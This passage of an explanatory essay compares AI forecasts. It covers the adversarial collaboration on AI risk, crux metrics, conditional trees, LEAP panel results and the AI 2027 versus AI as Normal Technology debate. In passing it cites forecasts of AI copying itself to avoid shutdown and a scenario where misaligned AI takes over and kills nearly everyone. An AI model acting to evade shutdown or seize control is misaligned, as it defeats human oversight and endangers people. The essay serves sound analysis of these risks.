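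The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics read background material on AI risk and questioned outside experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, where they summarised each other's views and looked for evidence that might settle the disagreement.

The main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an *existential catastrophe*, which the researchers defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried participants' fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk, not to anything the sceptics had said.

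Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. When asked for the other side's best arguments, each group gave a list that closely matched what that side had written. The study shows less about how persuadable people are in general, because the researchers chose participants who disagreed strongly.

### Agreement about the longer run

The two groups were much closer on other questions. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The groups also gave similar chances of at least one very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a severe fall in well-being.

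| When a very bad outcome happens | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100–2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200–3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

These are medians for each question, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%. The worried participants put almost all of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics put most of it later. Much of their disagreement over risk "by 2100" is therefore about timing.

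The two groups' dates differed most on when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The worried participants' median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, although both groups were almost equally confident of powerful AI by 2100. Sceptics expected that a long tail of important tasks would still need people and that physical skills would lag behind cognitive ones. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist but not be widely used, compared with 4% among worried participants. A forecaster's date for a capability may therefore be a poor guide to the same person's date for its impact.

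Some of the 405-year gap may come from the question's wording. In a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, the summary by Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024), Greenblatt asked whether AI would count as having replaced humans if people followed the advice of AI systems that truly represented their interests, or gradually turned themselves into machines. Participants who answered those questions differently were forecasting different events.

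### Looking for a crux

Since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 soon, the researchers looked for *cruxes*, questions that would resolve earlier, usually by 2030, and whose answers would change people's forecasts on the main question. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas. Participants spent about ten minutes each on the 33 most promising, and about an hour each on four questions.

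For each crux, participants estimated the chance that the event would happen and the chance of catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated the chance of catastrophe if it didn't. They used conservation of expected evidence, which says that the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must average out to the present forecast.

*Value of information* measures how much one person expects to learn from the answer. It is the expected improvement in the person's logarithmic score on the main question. If U is the catastrophe and C is the event in the crux, it equals

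P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not-C) × D(P(U given not-C), P(U)),

where D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). D is how much better someone who believes q expects to score by reporting q instead of p.

In one of the report's examples, Alice gives a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If AI does this, her forecast of catastrophe rises to 28%, so if it doesn't, her forecast must fall to 15.7%. D is 0.0184 in the first case and 0.0061 in the second, and the weighted average is 0.0104. Knowing whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.500, so the crux gives her about 2% of what perfect knowledge would. That is roughly as good as the highest-ranked cruxes were for the median worried participant.

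Sceptics could expect their forecasts to move even less. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance that it will later reach 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% forecast already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

*Value of discrimination* measures how much closer two people should expect their forecasts to become once they know the answer. If their forecasts are a and b, their disagreement is D(a, b) + D(b, a). The value of discrimination is their present disagreement minus the disagreement they should expect after learning the answer. It is negative if they should expect to disagree more. The two people may also disagree about how likely the crux is, so the researchers combine their probabilities by taking the geometric mean of the odds.

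Suppose Alice is 99% sure that AGI will arrive and Bob is 99% sure that it won't. If it arrived, both would put the chance of catastrophe at 60%. If it didn't, Alice would still say 60%, but Bob would say 0.4%. Their present forecasts of catastrophe are therefore 60% and 1%, which gives a disagreement of 2.95. That disagreement would fall to zero if AGI arrived and rise to 3.53 if it didn't. Their combined chance of arrival is 50%, so the expected disagreement after resolving this crux is 1.77, 40% less than at present.

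None of the real cruxes came close to this for the typical pair. The best of them asked whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The researchers calculated the value of discrimination for all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant. The pair in the middle gave these forecasts:

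| | Sceptic | Worried participant | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk after the finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if there is no such finding by 2030 | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The combined chance of the finding is 22%, and learning the answer to the question would reduce the pair's disagreement by 5.35% on average. Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7, though weighting the gaps in the table gives about one point. If METR reported these abilities, the pair would disagree more. They would disagree less only if years passed without the finding, which is more likely, because the worried participant would become less worried.

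Even this small gain depends on averaging the two participants' probabilities for the finding. With the worried participant's 31.5% alone, the expected gap afterwards is still 22.7 points. The gap shrinks only when the sceptic's lower probability is averaged in, because that makes the reassuring result more likely.

More generally, if two people agree on how likely a crux is to happen, learning whether it did can't reduce their expected disagreement on this measure, however much each would update. This may be one reason near-term questions did so little to bring the groups together, since experts and superforecasters in the tournament had often agreed about the next few years.

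Sharp disagreement about a crux doesn't guarantee that learning the answer would bring the two groups closer, either. Worried participants gave a median 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and sceptics gave 2%. Every sceptic gave a lower probability than every worried participant. Across both groups, ten people said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. Some saw explosive growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, while others thought it would show that people could control such systems. For the median pair, learning the answer would widen the disagreement by about 5%.

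Each group gave most weight to its own kind of expert. For worried participants, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. That result would not have changed the median sceptic's forecast at all. For sceptics, the most informative such question was whether the tournament's superforecasters would become more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants took such changes of mind as a sign of new evidence, but only from people whose reasoning they already trusted.

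### Conditional trees

The researchers asked about each crux separately, so their figures can't show how someone would respond to several surprises at once. A *conditional tree* covers such combinations by making later questions depend on the answers to earlier ones. The Forecasting Research Institute published a study of the method in August 2024.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI will pass some test by 2028. If it passes, they see a 50% chance that companies will widely adopt AI by 2030, and would put the chance of reaching the threshold by 2045 at 80% with wide adoption and 50% without. If AI fails the test, it may be more useful to ask whether researchers will find a new training method by 2030. The forecaster gives that a 30% chance, and would put the chance of reaching the threshold by 2045 at 40% with the new method and 15% without. Multiplying the probabilities along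 each branch and adding the results gives a 39.5% chance today of reaching the threshold by 2045. The tree also commits the forecaster to holding one of four stated probabilities in 2030, which makes it harder to explain away the results afterwards.

According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the study involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters. The main question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Metaculus then invited the public to forecast that question and the four earlier events the study had found most informative. It also asked how likely AI would be to cause that fall in population if each earlier event did or did not happen.

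Two people can also use a tree to locate their disagreement. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests taking another person's tree and filling in one's own probabilities. If the probabilities differ mainly at one branch, they know what to argue about. But someone who divides the problem differently may find that none of the other person's branches match their own reasons.

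### A panel that answers the same questions again

The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in 2025. It surveys AI scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers and economists every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the rest from disagreement between experts. Adopting a single expert's distribution therefore leaves out about half of the group's uncertainty.

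The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, and running the system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. (A footnote in the same report gives a different definition, based on outperforming the best humans at the vast majority of non-physical tasks.)

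The panel estimated the chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, assuming they would, the year they would first agree. The median expert gave an 80% chance and a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Because of that condition, the median expert's answers imply that the chance of AGI reaches 50% later than 2050. If one person had given these figures, the overall chance would be 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 50% by around 2057 and 60% by 2065. The definition is also demanding, since a single hard-to-automate occupation is enough to delay AGI.

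A forum post in November 2025 pointed out a major flaw in how the Forecasting Research Institute's first report on LEAP treated a question that the panel itself would judge. Panellists had estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress as the best description of AI in 2030, which is different from the chance of each scenario. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 30% of the panel to call it rapid. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its report. The AGI question avoids this error because panellists estimate the probability that a majority will agree, but it is still partly a forecast of opinion.

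The panel also forecast METR's time horizons. When the wave opened, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that this was already in the range of both forecasts, with more than seven months of the year left.

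To go from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December, the horizon would have to double about every seven months, which was METR's long-run rate and slower than its recent one. The median expert forecast an eight-hour horizon in 2030. Together, the two answers imply that from 2027 the horizon would double only every two and a half to three years. The median superforecaster expected a milder slowdown, with an eight-hour horizon in 2028.

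Experts' and superforecasters' views moved closer together when the same question was repeated, which did not happen in the debates. In 2025 and again in 2026, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them roughly halved in nine months. The question and participants differed from those in the 2023 study, but events may change sceptical forecasters' minds more than arguments do.

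### Whether near-term errors carry over

The superforecasters were further off than the experts on AI benchmarks in 2022, and LEAP's experts may be making a similar mistake now. One could conclude that their long-run dates are also too late. A person's forecasts for 2025 and 2050 presumably depend on the same view of how fast AI improves, and repeated errors in the same direction suggest a bias worth correcting.

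However, a benchmark may be a poor measure of the threshold. Suppose someone in 2022 expected AI to win an Olympiad gold medal in 2035 and AGI to arrive 15 years later, in 2050. The medal came in 2025. If they keep the 15-year gap, their AGI forecast moves to 2040. If they decide instead that the Olympiad was easier for AI than they had thought and shows less about general ability, they can keep the 2050 date and widen the gap to 25 years. Both responses are consistent, and the medal alone can't show which is right. A forecaster who wrote down beforehand what the medal would mean has less freedom to choose the more convenient response.

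In 2023, the sceptics said that if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030, their median estimate of the risk of catastrophe would rise from 0.10% to 0.12%. By their own account, being wrong about AI's progress in mathematics should barely change their view of the risk. But they considered each surprise separately, and an outsider who sees several in a row has reason to doubt the conditional forecasts too.

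The tournament offers weak direct evidence. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their views on long-run risks. But accuracy on hydrogen prices and bioweapons may have little to do with judgement about AI, and the AI questions alone are too few and too closely related for a good test.

Research on other subjects doesn't settle the matter either. In one large project that compared superforecasters with other forecasters, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Tetlock and colleagues also studied 25-year forecasts and found that experts beat simple extrapolation from base rates on some kinds of question, though they were much less accurate than on forecasts of two years or less. Forecasters can therefore retain some skill over decades, but those questions were about slow changes in world politics.

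Errors in forecasting benchmark results matter most for forecasts of other capability thresholds. They are a good reason to bring forward the LEAP experts' date for an eight-hour time horizon, and some reason to bring forward their date for AGI. They are a much weaker reason to revise the sceptics' forecast of 2450, which depends on how long institutions, robots and the physical world take to catch up. Most of the sceptics already expected powerful AI this century, so it could arrive decades earlier than they thought without contradicting their view of what happens next.

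Most of the 2023 study's questions will resolve in 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much a group's accuracy about 2030 should increase trust in its forecast for 2100. Even the 2030 answers may not separate the groups clearly. One question from the 2022 tournament asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts' logarithmic score will be better by 2.2 points. If he doesn't, the superforecasters' score will be better by only 0.08 points, so it would take about 26 results in their favour to offset one in the experts' favour.

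## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology: two camps with a scenario each

Two texts have come to represent positions in the public debate much like those of the worried experts and the sceptics in the tournaments. They appeared two weeks apart in April 2025, by coincidence. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, describes how automated AI research could lead to superintelligence by the end of 2027. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did.

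A *scenario* is one detailed story of how events could unfold, rather than a probability distribution over many. *AI 2027* is a scenario with a date on every chapter. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a future with much more advanced AI, in which people remain in control and much of their work is supervising it, but they don't say when that future will arrive.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

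*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which builds AI systems mainly to speed up its own research. The systems help find better algorithms, which the company uses to build better systems. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure this speedup with a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The comparison includes time spent waiting for experiments.

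| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's system | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5x |
| By January 2027 | Latest version of Agent-1 | 2x |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as the top human research engineers | 3x |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4x |

Even in AI 2027, bottlenecks slow research. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at thirty times human speed. Yet research goes only four times faster, because coding is just one part of it and extra coders bring diminishing returns. The systems still lack "research taste", the judgement to choose which experiments to run. OpenBrain then trains them in that too, and by December 2027 it has a superintelligence, a system much better than the best people at every cognitive task.

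Up to the end of 2026, the scenario mostly extends existing trends in computation, algorithms and benchmark scores. The case for a superhuman coder in early 2027 rests on METR's time horizons and the assumption that their growth keeps accelerating. The authors have less evidence for what follows. In the story, AI goes from nearly matching human research engineers to surpassing everyone at everything in about a year, but they thought this could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. In his 2026 interview on AXRP, Lifland gave a median of two years from an automated coder to superintelligence, and about a 20% chance that it would take more than ten.

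The threshold in this chain is a capability inside one company, and the wider consequences follow from it. In the scenario, China steals Agent-2, and robots build factories that build more robots. By 2030, AI systems either run the world and kill nearly everyone or, in a second ending, remain under human control.

### From invention to adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new method to its effect on society into four stages. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each: researchers invent large language models, companies turn them into products such as code editors, individuals start using those products to make simple apps, and eventually software becomes personal to each user. Each stage has its own speed limit, because products have to become reliable, users have to learn what they are good for, and organisations and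 laws have to change.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is largely historical. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign them around the new motors. Prospect reports two more recent examples from the essay. Systems for predicting medical conditions such as sepsis often fail in real hospitals, and self-driving cars have taken far longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares Waymo's cars, which still couldn't drive on freeways or in snow after twenty years of development, with AlphaZero, which took three hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most valuable work to resemble driving more than chess.

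Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The blogger oliviahelens disputes this in *AI is Not Normal Technology*. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on a given day. It also reports that the share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

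The first of these figures may mainly show that the models were hard to find, since use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. That supports their distinction between models and products, but it also shows that a design change can quickly remove a delay.

Newer data give some support to both camps. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor predict this pattern. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace it would take almost another decade to reach 80%, and reorganising a business around AI is a much bigger change than using it. On the other hand, *AI 2027* gave OpenBrain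 revenue of $35 billion for 2026, and OpenAI was already earning at a rate of more than $40 billion a year by August, according to The Business Times.

Narayanan and Kapoor's threshold is a large effect on the economy and daily life. A system could therefore cross *AI 2027*'s threshold years before it crossed theirs, so comparing "2027" with "decades" exaggerates how much the two texts disagree about any single event. Narayanan and Kapoor say their slow timeline doesn't depend on capabilities stalling, so a new breakthrough shouldn't count against it, just as the disappointment over GPT-5 shouldn't count in its favour. Their position is consistent, but it means only evidence about products and adoption can test most of their view.

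### What detail does to a forecast

Adding a detail to a story can't make it more probable, because the detail is one more thing that has to be true. People often judge the more detailed story to be more probable anyway, a mistake that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the *conjunction fallacy* in *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983). They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned about discrimination, and asked 142 students whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second, even though anyone who fits the second description also fits the first.

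Professionals also judge detailed scenarios to be more likely than the simpler events they contain. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second's was 0.47%. The combined event was less probable, but it seemed about three times as likely because the invasion gave a reason for the break.

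People also misjudge long chains of steps. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, most people preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90% red than on a single draw from a bag that was half red, even though the chance of seven in a row is only 48%. People also preferred the single draw from the half-red bag to a bet on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance.

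In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman attributed these preferences to *anchoring*, in which people start from a number in front of them, here the chance on a single draw, and adjust too little. In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel that stopped at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African. The median answer was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

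These errors affect the two texts differently. Superintelligence arrives on *AI 2027*'s schedule only if every step goes quickly. A reader who gives each of seven steps a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones happened, should give the whole chain 48%, and at 80% per step only 21%. In Narayanan and Kapoor's chain, one slow stage is enough to delay the result. If each of their four stages has an independent 30% chance of taking decades, the chance that at least one does is 76%. Bar-Hillel's subjects would probably have overestimated the chance that every step goes quickly and underestimated the chance that at least one stage is slow.

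This criticism of *AI 2027* has limits. Lifland points out that the scenario's steps are correlated, because if full coding automation turns out to need little computation, superintelligence probably will too. Many of the details are also irrelevant to the date. The theft of Agent-2, for example, makes the scenario less probable, but superintelligence could arrive in 2027 without it. The chance that it arrives that year is the total over all the scenarios in which it does, so showing that one of them is unlikely is weak evidence about the date.

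Lifland defended the format in the AXRP interview. A vague forecast is more likely to be right but gives readers less to argue with. Writing down only the most likely event at each point also produces a story in which too little happens. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance of it happening at least once in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 63%. Lifland thinks the team should perhaps have included more surprises, even though critics would have attacked each one as far-fetched.

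He also thinks the authors learned from the exercise. They tried to write an ending in which governments slowed AI development long enough to make it safe, but couldn't find a plausible route to one. They also had to name the goals a misaligned AI would have, and he put the probability that their guess was right at perhaps 10% or 20%.

These are good reasons to write scenarios, and especially to write several instead of one. The team had hoped that other people would write rival scenarios, and Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared. The title also led readers to focus on 2027 more than he had expected. The story may have anchored the team as well. Lifland said that moving the takeoff to 2028, or making it twice as slow, would have meant a lot of rewriting, so the forecasts they finished late in the project mostly explained the story instead of changing it.

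Tversky and Kahneman found a partial remedy in asking for counts instead of percentages. When they asked how many of 100 men in a health survey fitted each description, the share of people who made the error fell from 65% to 25%. A reader of *AI 2027* could imagine 100 possible futures and count how many contain a superhuman coder by March 2027, then how many of those also contain a superintelligence by December.

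### Whether there is a middle ground

Many readers have looked for a date or scenario between those of the two camps. Narayanan and Kapoor warn in their guide that finding one is surprisingly hard. They think each text is based on a coherent view of cause and effect, so someone who combines pieces of both may end up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wholly wrong than slightly wrong. They also suggest that their position may already be the moderate one, since they expect larger effects on work than most economists do.

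They are right about the most common way of finding a middle, splitting the difference between two dates. If one camp says 2027 and a sceptic says 2060, the average is the middle of 2043, but neither side's reasoning leads to that date. Anchoring makes the problem worse. In the United Nations experiment, the midpoint between the two groups' answers was 35%, which depended partly on where the wheel had stopped. Similarly, the average of the two most famous dates depends on which texts became famous.

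A difference over causes can also be a matter of degree. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI can't overcome the main limits on its use by improving its own technical design, because those limits come from laws, organisations and the need for real-world testing. *AI 2027* predicts that sufficiently capable AI will get through or around most of them. Suppose society would take 30 years to adapt to AI at the normal pace, and AI can make a share *s* of that process ten times faster. The whole process then takes 30 × (1 − *s* + *s*/10) years.

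| Share of the process that AI can speed up | Years to adapt |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30 |
| 50% | 16.5 |
| 90% | 5.7 |
| 100% | 3 |

*AI as Normal Technology* is near the top of this table and *AI 2027* is near the bottom. The second row, where AI makes half of the process ten times faster, is also internally consistent. AI might speed up software testing and paperwork while leaving clinical trials, construction and elections at their usual pace. Making AI's half a hundred times faster instead would reduce the total only from 16.5 years to 15.2, so the date depends mainly on the half that AI can't speed up. Researchers could estimate the share that AI can't speed up in each industry, which would give an intermediate estimate with a causal explanation.

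A forecaster can also expect capabilities to advance quickly and adoption to be slow. Most of the sceptics in the 2023 study of AI risk did, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say impacts will be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly.

The *AI as Normal Technology* camp is more reluctant to give dates. When the *AI 2027* camp asks it to describe 2035 or 2045, it replies that such scenarios make sense only within the other worldview, because people and institutions could still choose very different futures. It calls its own view as much a prescription as a prediction. Uncertainty about human choices is a good reason for a wide distribution, but without probabilities, nobody can tell how wide the camp's distribution is or score it later.

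### What the two sides agreed on

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a July workshop where some of the authors spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, wrote the first draft. Narayanan and Kapoor revised it with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, another author of *AI 2027*.

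The article lists eleven points of agreement. Six concern policy, including that nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI with human values, that AI systems shouldn't control critical infrastructure, and that governments should watch for rapid, secret progress. The other five are forecasts, and several depend on the term *strong AGI*. The article defines this roughly as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything they can, faster and more cheaply.

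All five authors agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, but that strong AGI would not be one if it arrived within a decade. They also agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet, and that it might soon beat human experts on most existing benchmarks. None would be very surprised if AI remained unable to reliably book a flight on an ordinary website through 2029. They expected the world of early 2029 to look much like that of 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to make scientific discoveries on its own.

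Beyond that, they disagreed. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland of *AI 2027* thought strong AGI more likely than not within ten years, with medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to remain better than the best AI at many jobs for at least fifty years. They also doubted that anyone could create strong AGI in a laboratory, because they thought it would have to learn from real-world use, which limits the pace of development.

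The joint article is less informative about which observations would change either side's mind. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed, but that is the event being forecast, so it gives no warning. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that improves them. That could happen before strong AGI, but the article doesn't specify how much automation would count. The AI 2027 side names no observation that would make it expect AI to be a normal technology. The authors said they were working together on measures that would distinguish the two futures.

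Four predictions can be compared with what had happened by December 2026. The first, from the joint article, was that a single AI system might match or beat the best humans on all the main benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, perhaps even on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs that test, reported a best score of about 0.5% in March 2026. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on its standard setup and 99.9% on one that used features designed by OpenAI. Progress has therefore been at least as fast as the article said it might be, although a prediction that something might happen is hard to get wrong.

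Flaws in another benchmark support Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about what these scores measure. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well models fix software bugs, was no longer useful. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests, which rejected correct solutions.

The second prediction was that automating parts of AI research would speed it up, "but not dramatically so". METR's estimate of a 1.7x speed-up from AI at Anthropic could support either side, since nobody had said what "dramatically" meant. The estimate can be compared with *AI 2027* after an adjustment, because the scenario's multiplier applies only to algorithms, which *AI 2027* treats as about half of AI progress. If computation grew at its usual rate, algorithms would have to improve 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be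 1.7 times as fast. That is between the 2x of the latest Agent-1 and the 3x of Agent-2 in January 2027, so the scenario was roughly on schedule on METR's central estimate. At the bottom of METR's range, a total speed-up of 1.1x, AI's contribution would be close to nothing.

The third prediction, that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, no longer has the support of everyone who signed it. The *AI 2027* camp had agreed to it "only barely", and by November 2026, about a year later, Kokotajlo and Lifland had median forecasts around the end of 2027 for a very similar threshold.

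The fourth comes from Narayanan and Kapoor alone. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues published a preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, in which AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity. Giving to charity isn't clearly against the giver's interests, so the prediction may still hold as worded. But Narayanan and Kapoor chose persuasion as an example of a task where AI had little room to surpass skilled people, and that now looks doubtful.

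### How the camps have moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland have publicly moved their dates both earlier and later. Narayanan and Kapoor publish no dates, so changes in their views are harder to see, but the guide records two. They had at first dismissed the feeling that AI was spreading unusually fast as a cognitive bias. They now think the feeling has a real cause, because companies can release a new capability to everyone at once and people constantly have to decide whether to use it. This brings them slightly closer to the other camp. They also came to think that recursive self-improvement would require solving many more research problems than they had realised, which takes them further away.

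The larger change is in what people mean by a long timeline. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and formerly on OpenAI's board, described this in her April 2025 essay *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky had to argue at length that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. By 2025, Toner noted, even the prominent sceptic Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, was saying that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade. She concluded that people can still argue that human-level AI is extremely unlikely within twenty years, but that this is now a minority position and the burden of proof is on them.

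The surveys of AI researchers partly support her. "Long" timelines have become short, but mainly for what AI will be able to do. Since 2016, the time researchers expect it to take before machines can do every task has fallen from 45 years to 18, but they still expect full automation of labor to take more than 70 years. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect people to outperform AI at many jobs 50 years from now.

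Labels such as "sceptic" are therefore a poor guide to when someone expects human-level AI. A person whose forecast shortened from fifty years to fifteen could have remained a sceptic throughout, because the other camp's forecasts shortened too. Toner's point also matters for planning, since fifteen years is not long for a government to build expertise and pass laws.

### Whether the dispute is philosophical

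If each camp interprets the same facts through its own worldview, more data may never settle the argument. Fisher and Severini came close to this conclusion in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), three months before either text appeared. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AGI soon and think it will change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They then split each camp into strong and weak positions. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it probable. Strong skeptics think nobody can usefully forecast that far ahead, while weak ones make such forecasts but expect slower growth.

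*AI 2027* takes the weak transformationalist position in this classification, because it gives probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor are harder to place. They expect AI to transform society eventually, but they refuse to forecast beyond a certain horizon, as a strong sceptic would.

Fisher and Severini argue that every position depends on answers to three questions that science can't settle: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead it makes sense to predict technology, and whether progress will accelerate, stay steady or stagnate. They conclude that the dispute "cannot simply be reduced to questions of empirics".

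The two camps mostly agree that non-biological intelligence is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks. Recognising AGI is a more serious problem, because they regard it as a property of a system together with its surroundings, and doubt that people will necessarily know afterwards whether anyone has built it. Precise definitions, such as those used in forecasting tournaments, reduce this problem but don't remove it.

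Fisher and Severini's own examples show that the question about the pace of progress is more open to evidence than they allow. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025, which did not happen. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population, but about 92% of Americans now use the internet.

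Fisher and Severini describe progress as a contest between innovations and bottlenecks, parts of which economists can measure. They cite a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in which research productivity halved about every 13 years. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is evidence of the opposite trend in one field. Both results should change a reasonable person's probabilities for the next thirty years, though neither settles what will happen.

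How far ahead to forecast is the most philosophical of the three questions, because it depends partly on what the forecast is for, but evidence still helps answer it. If forecasters retain some skill over 25 years, as Tetlock and colleagues found for some political questions, the case for refusing to forecast that far ahead is weaker.

The camps disagree about what happens once AI does most AI research. This is a factual question, even though AI had not reached that point by 2025 and the answer may come late. The failed search for disagreements at the 2025 workshop suggests that the camps expect the same things for the next few years, but it doesn't show that Fisher and Severini are right, because two causal theories can make the same predictions for years and then diverge.

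Fisher and Severini also point out that beliefs about when AGI will arrive can affect when it does. If companies and governments think AGI is inevitable, each has a reason to reach it first, and their competition makes it arrive sooner. But an alarming forecast could also lead to regulation that delays the predicted event. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

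## Broad timelines: one wide distribution in place of two camps

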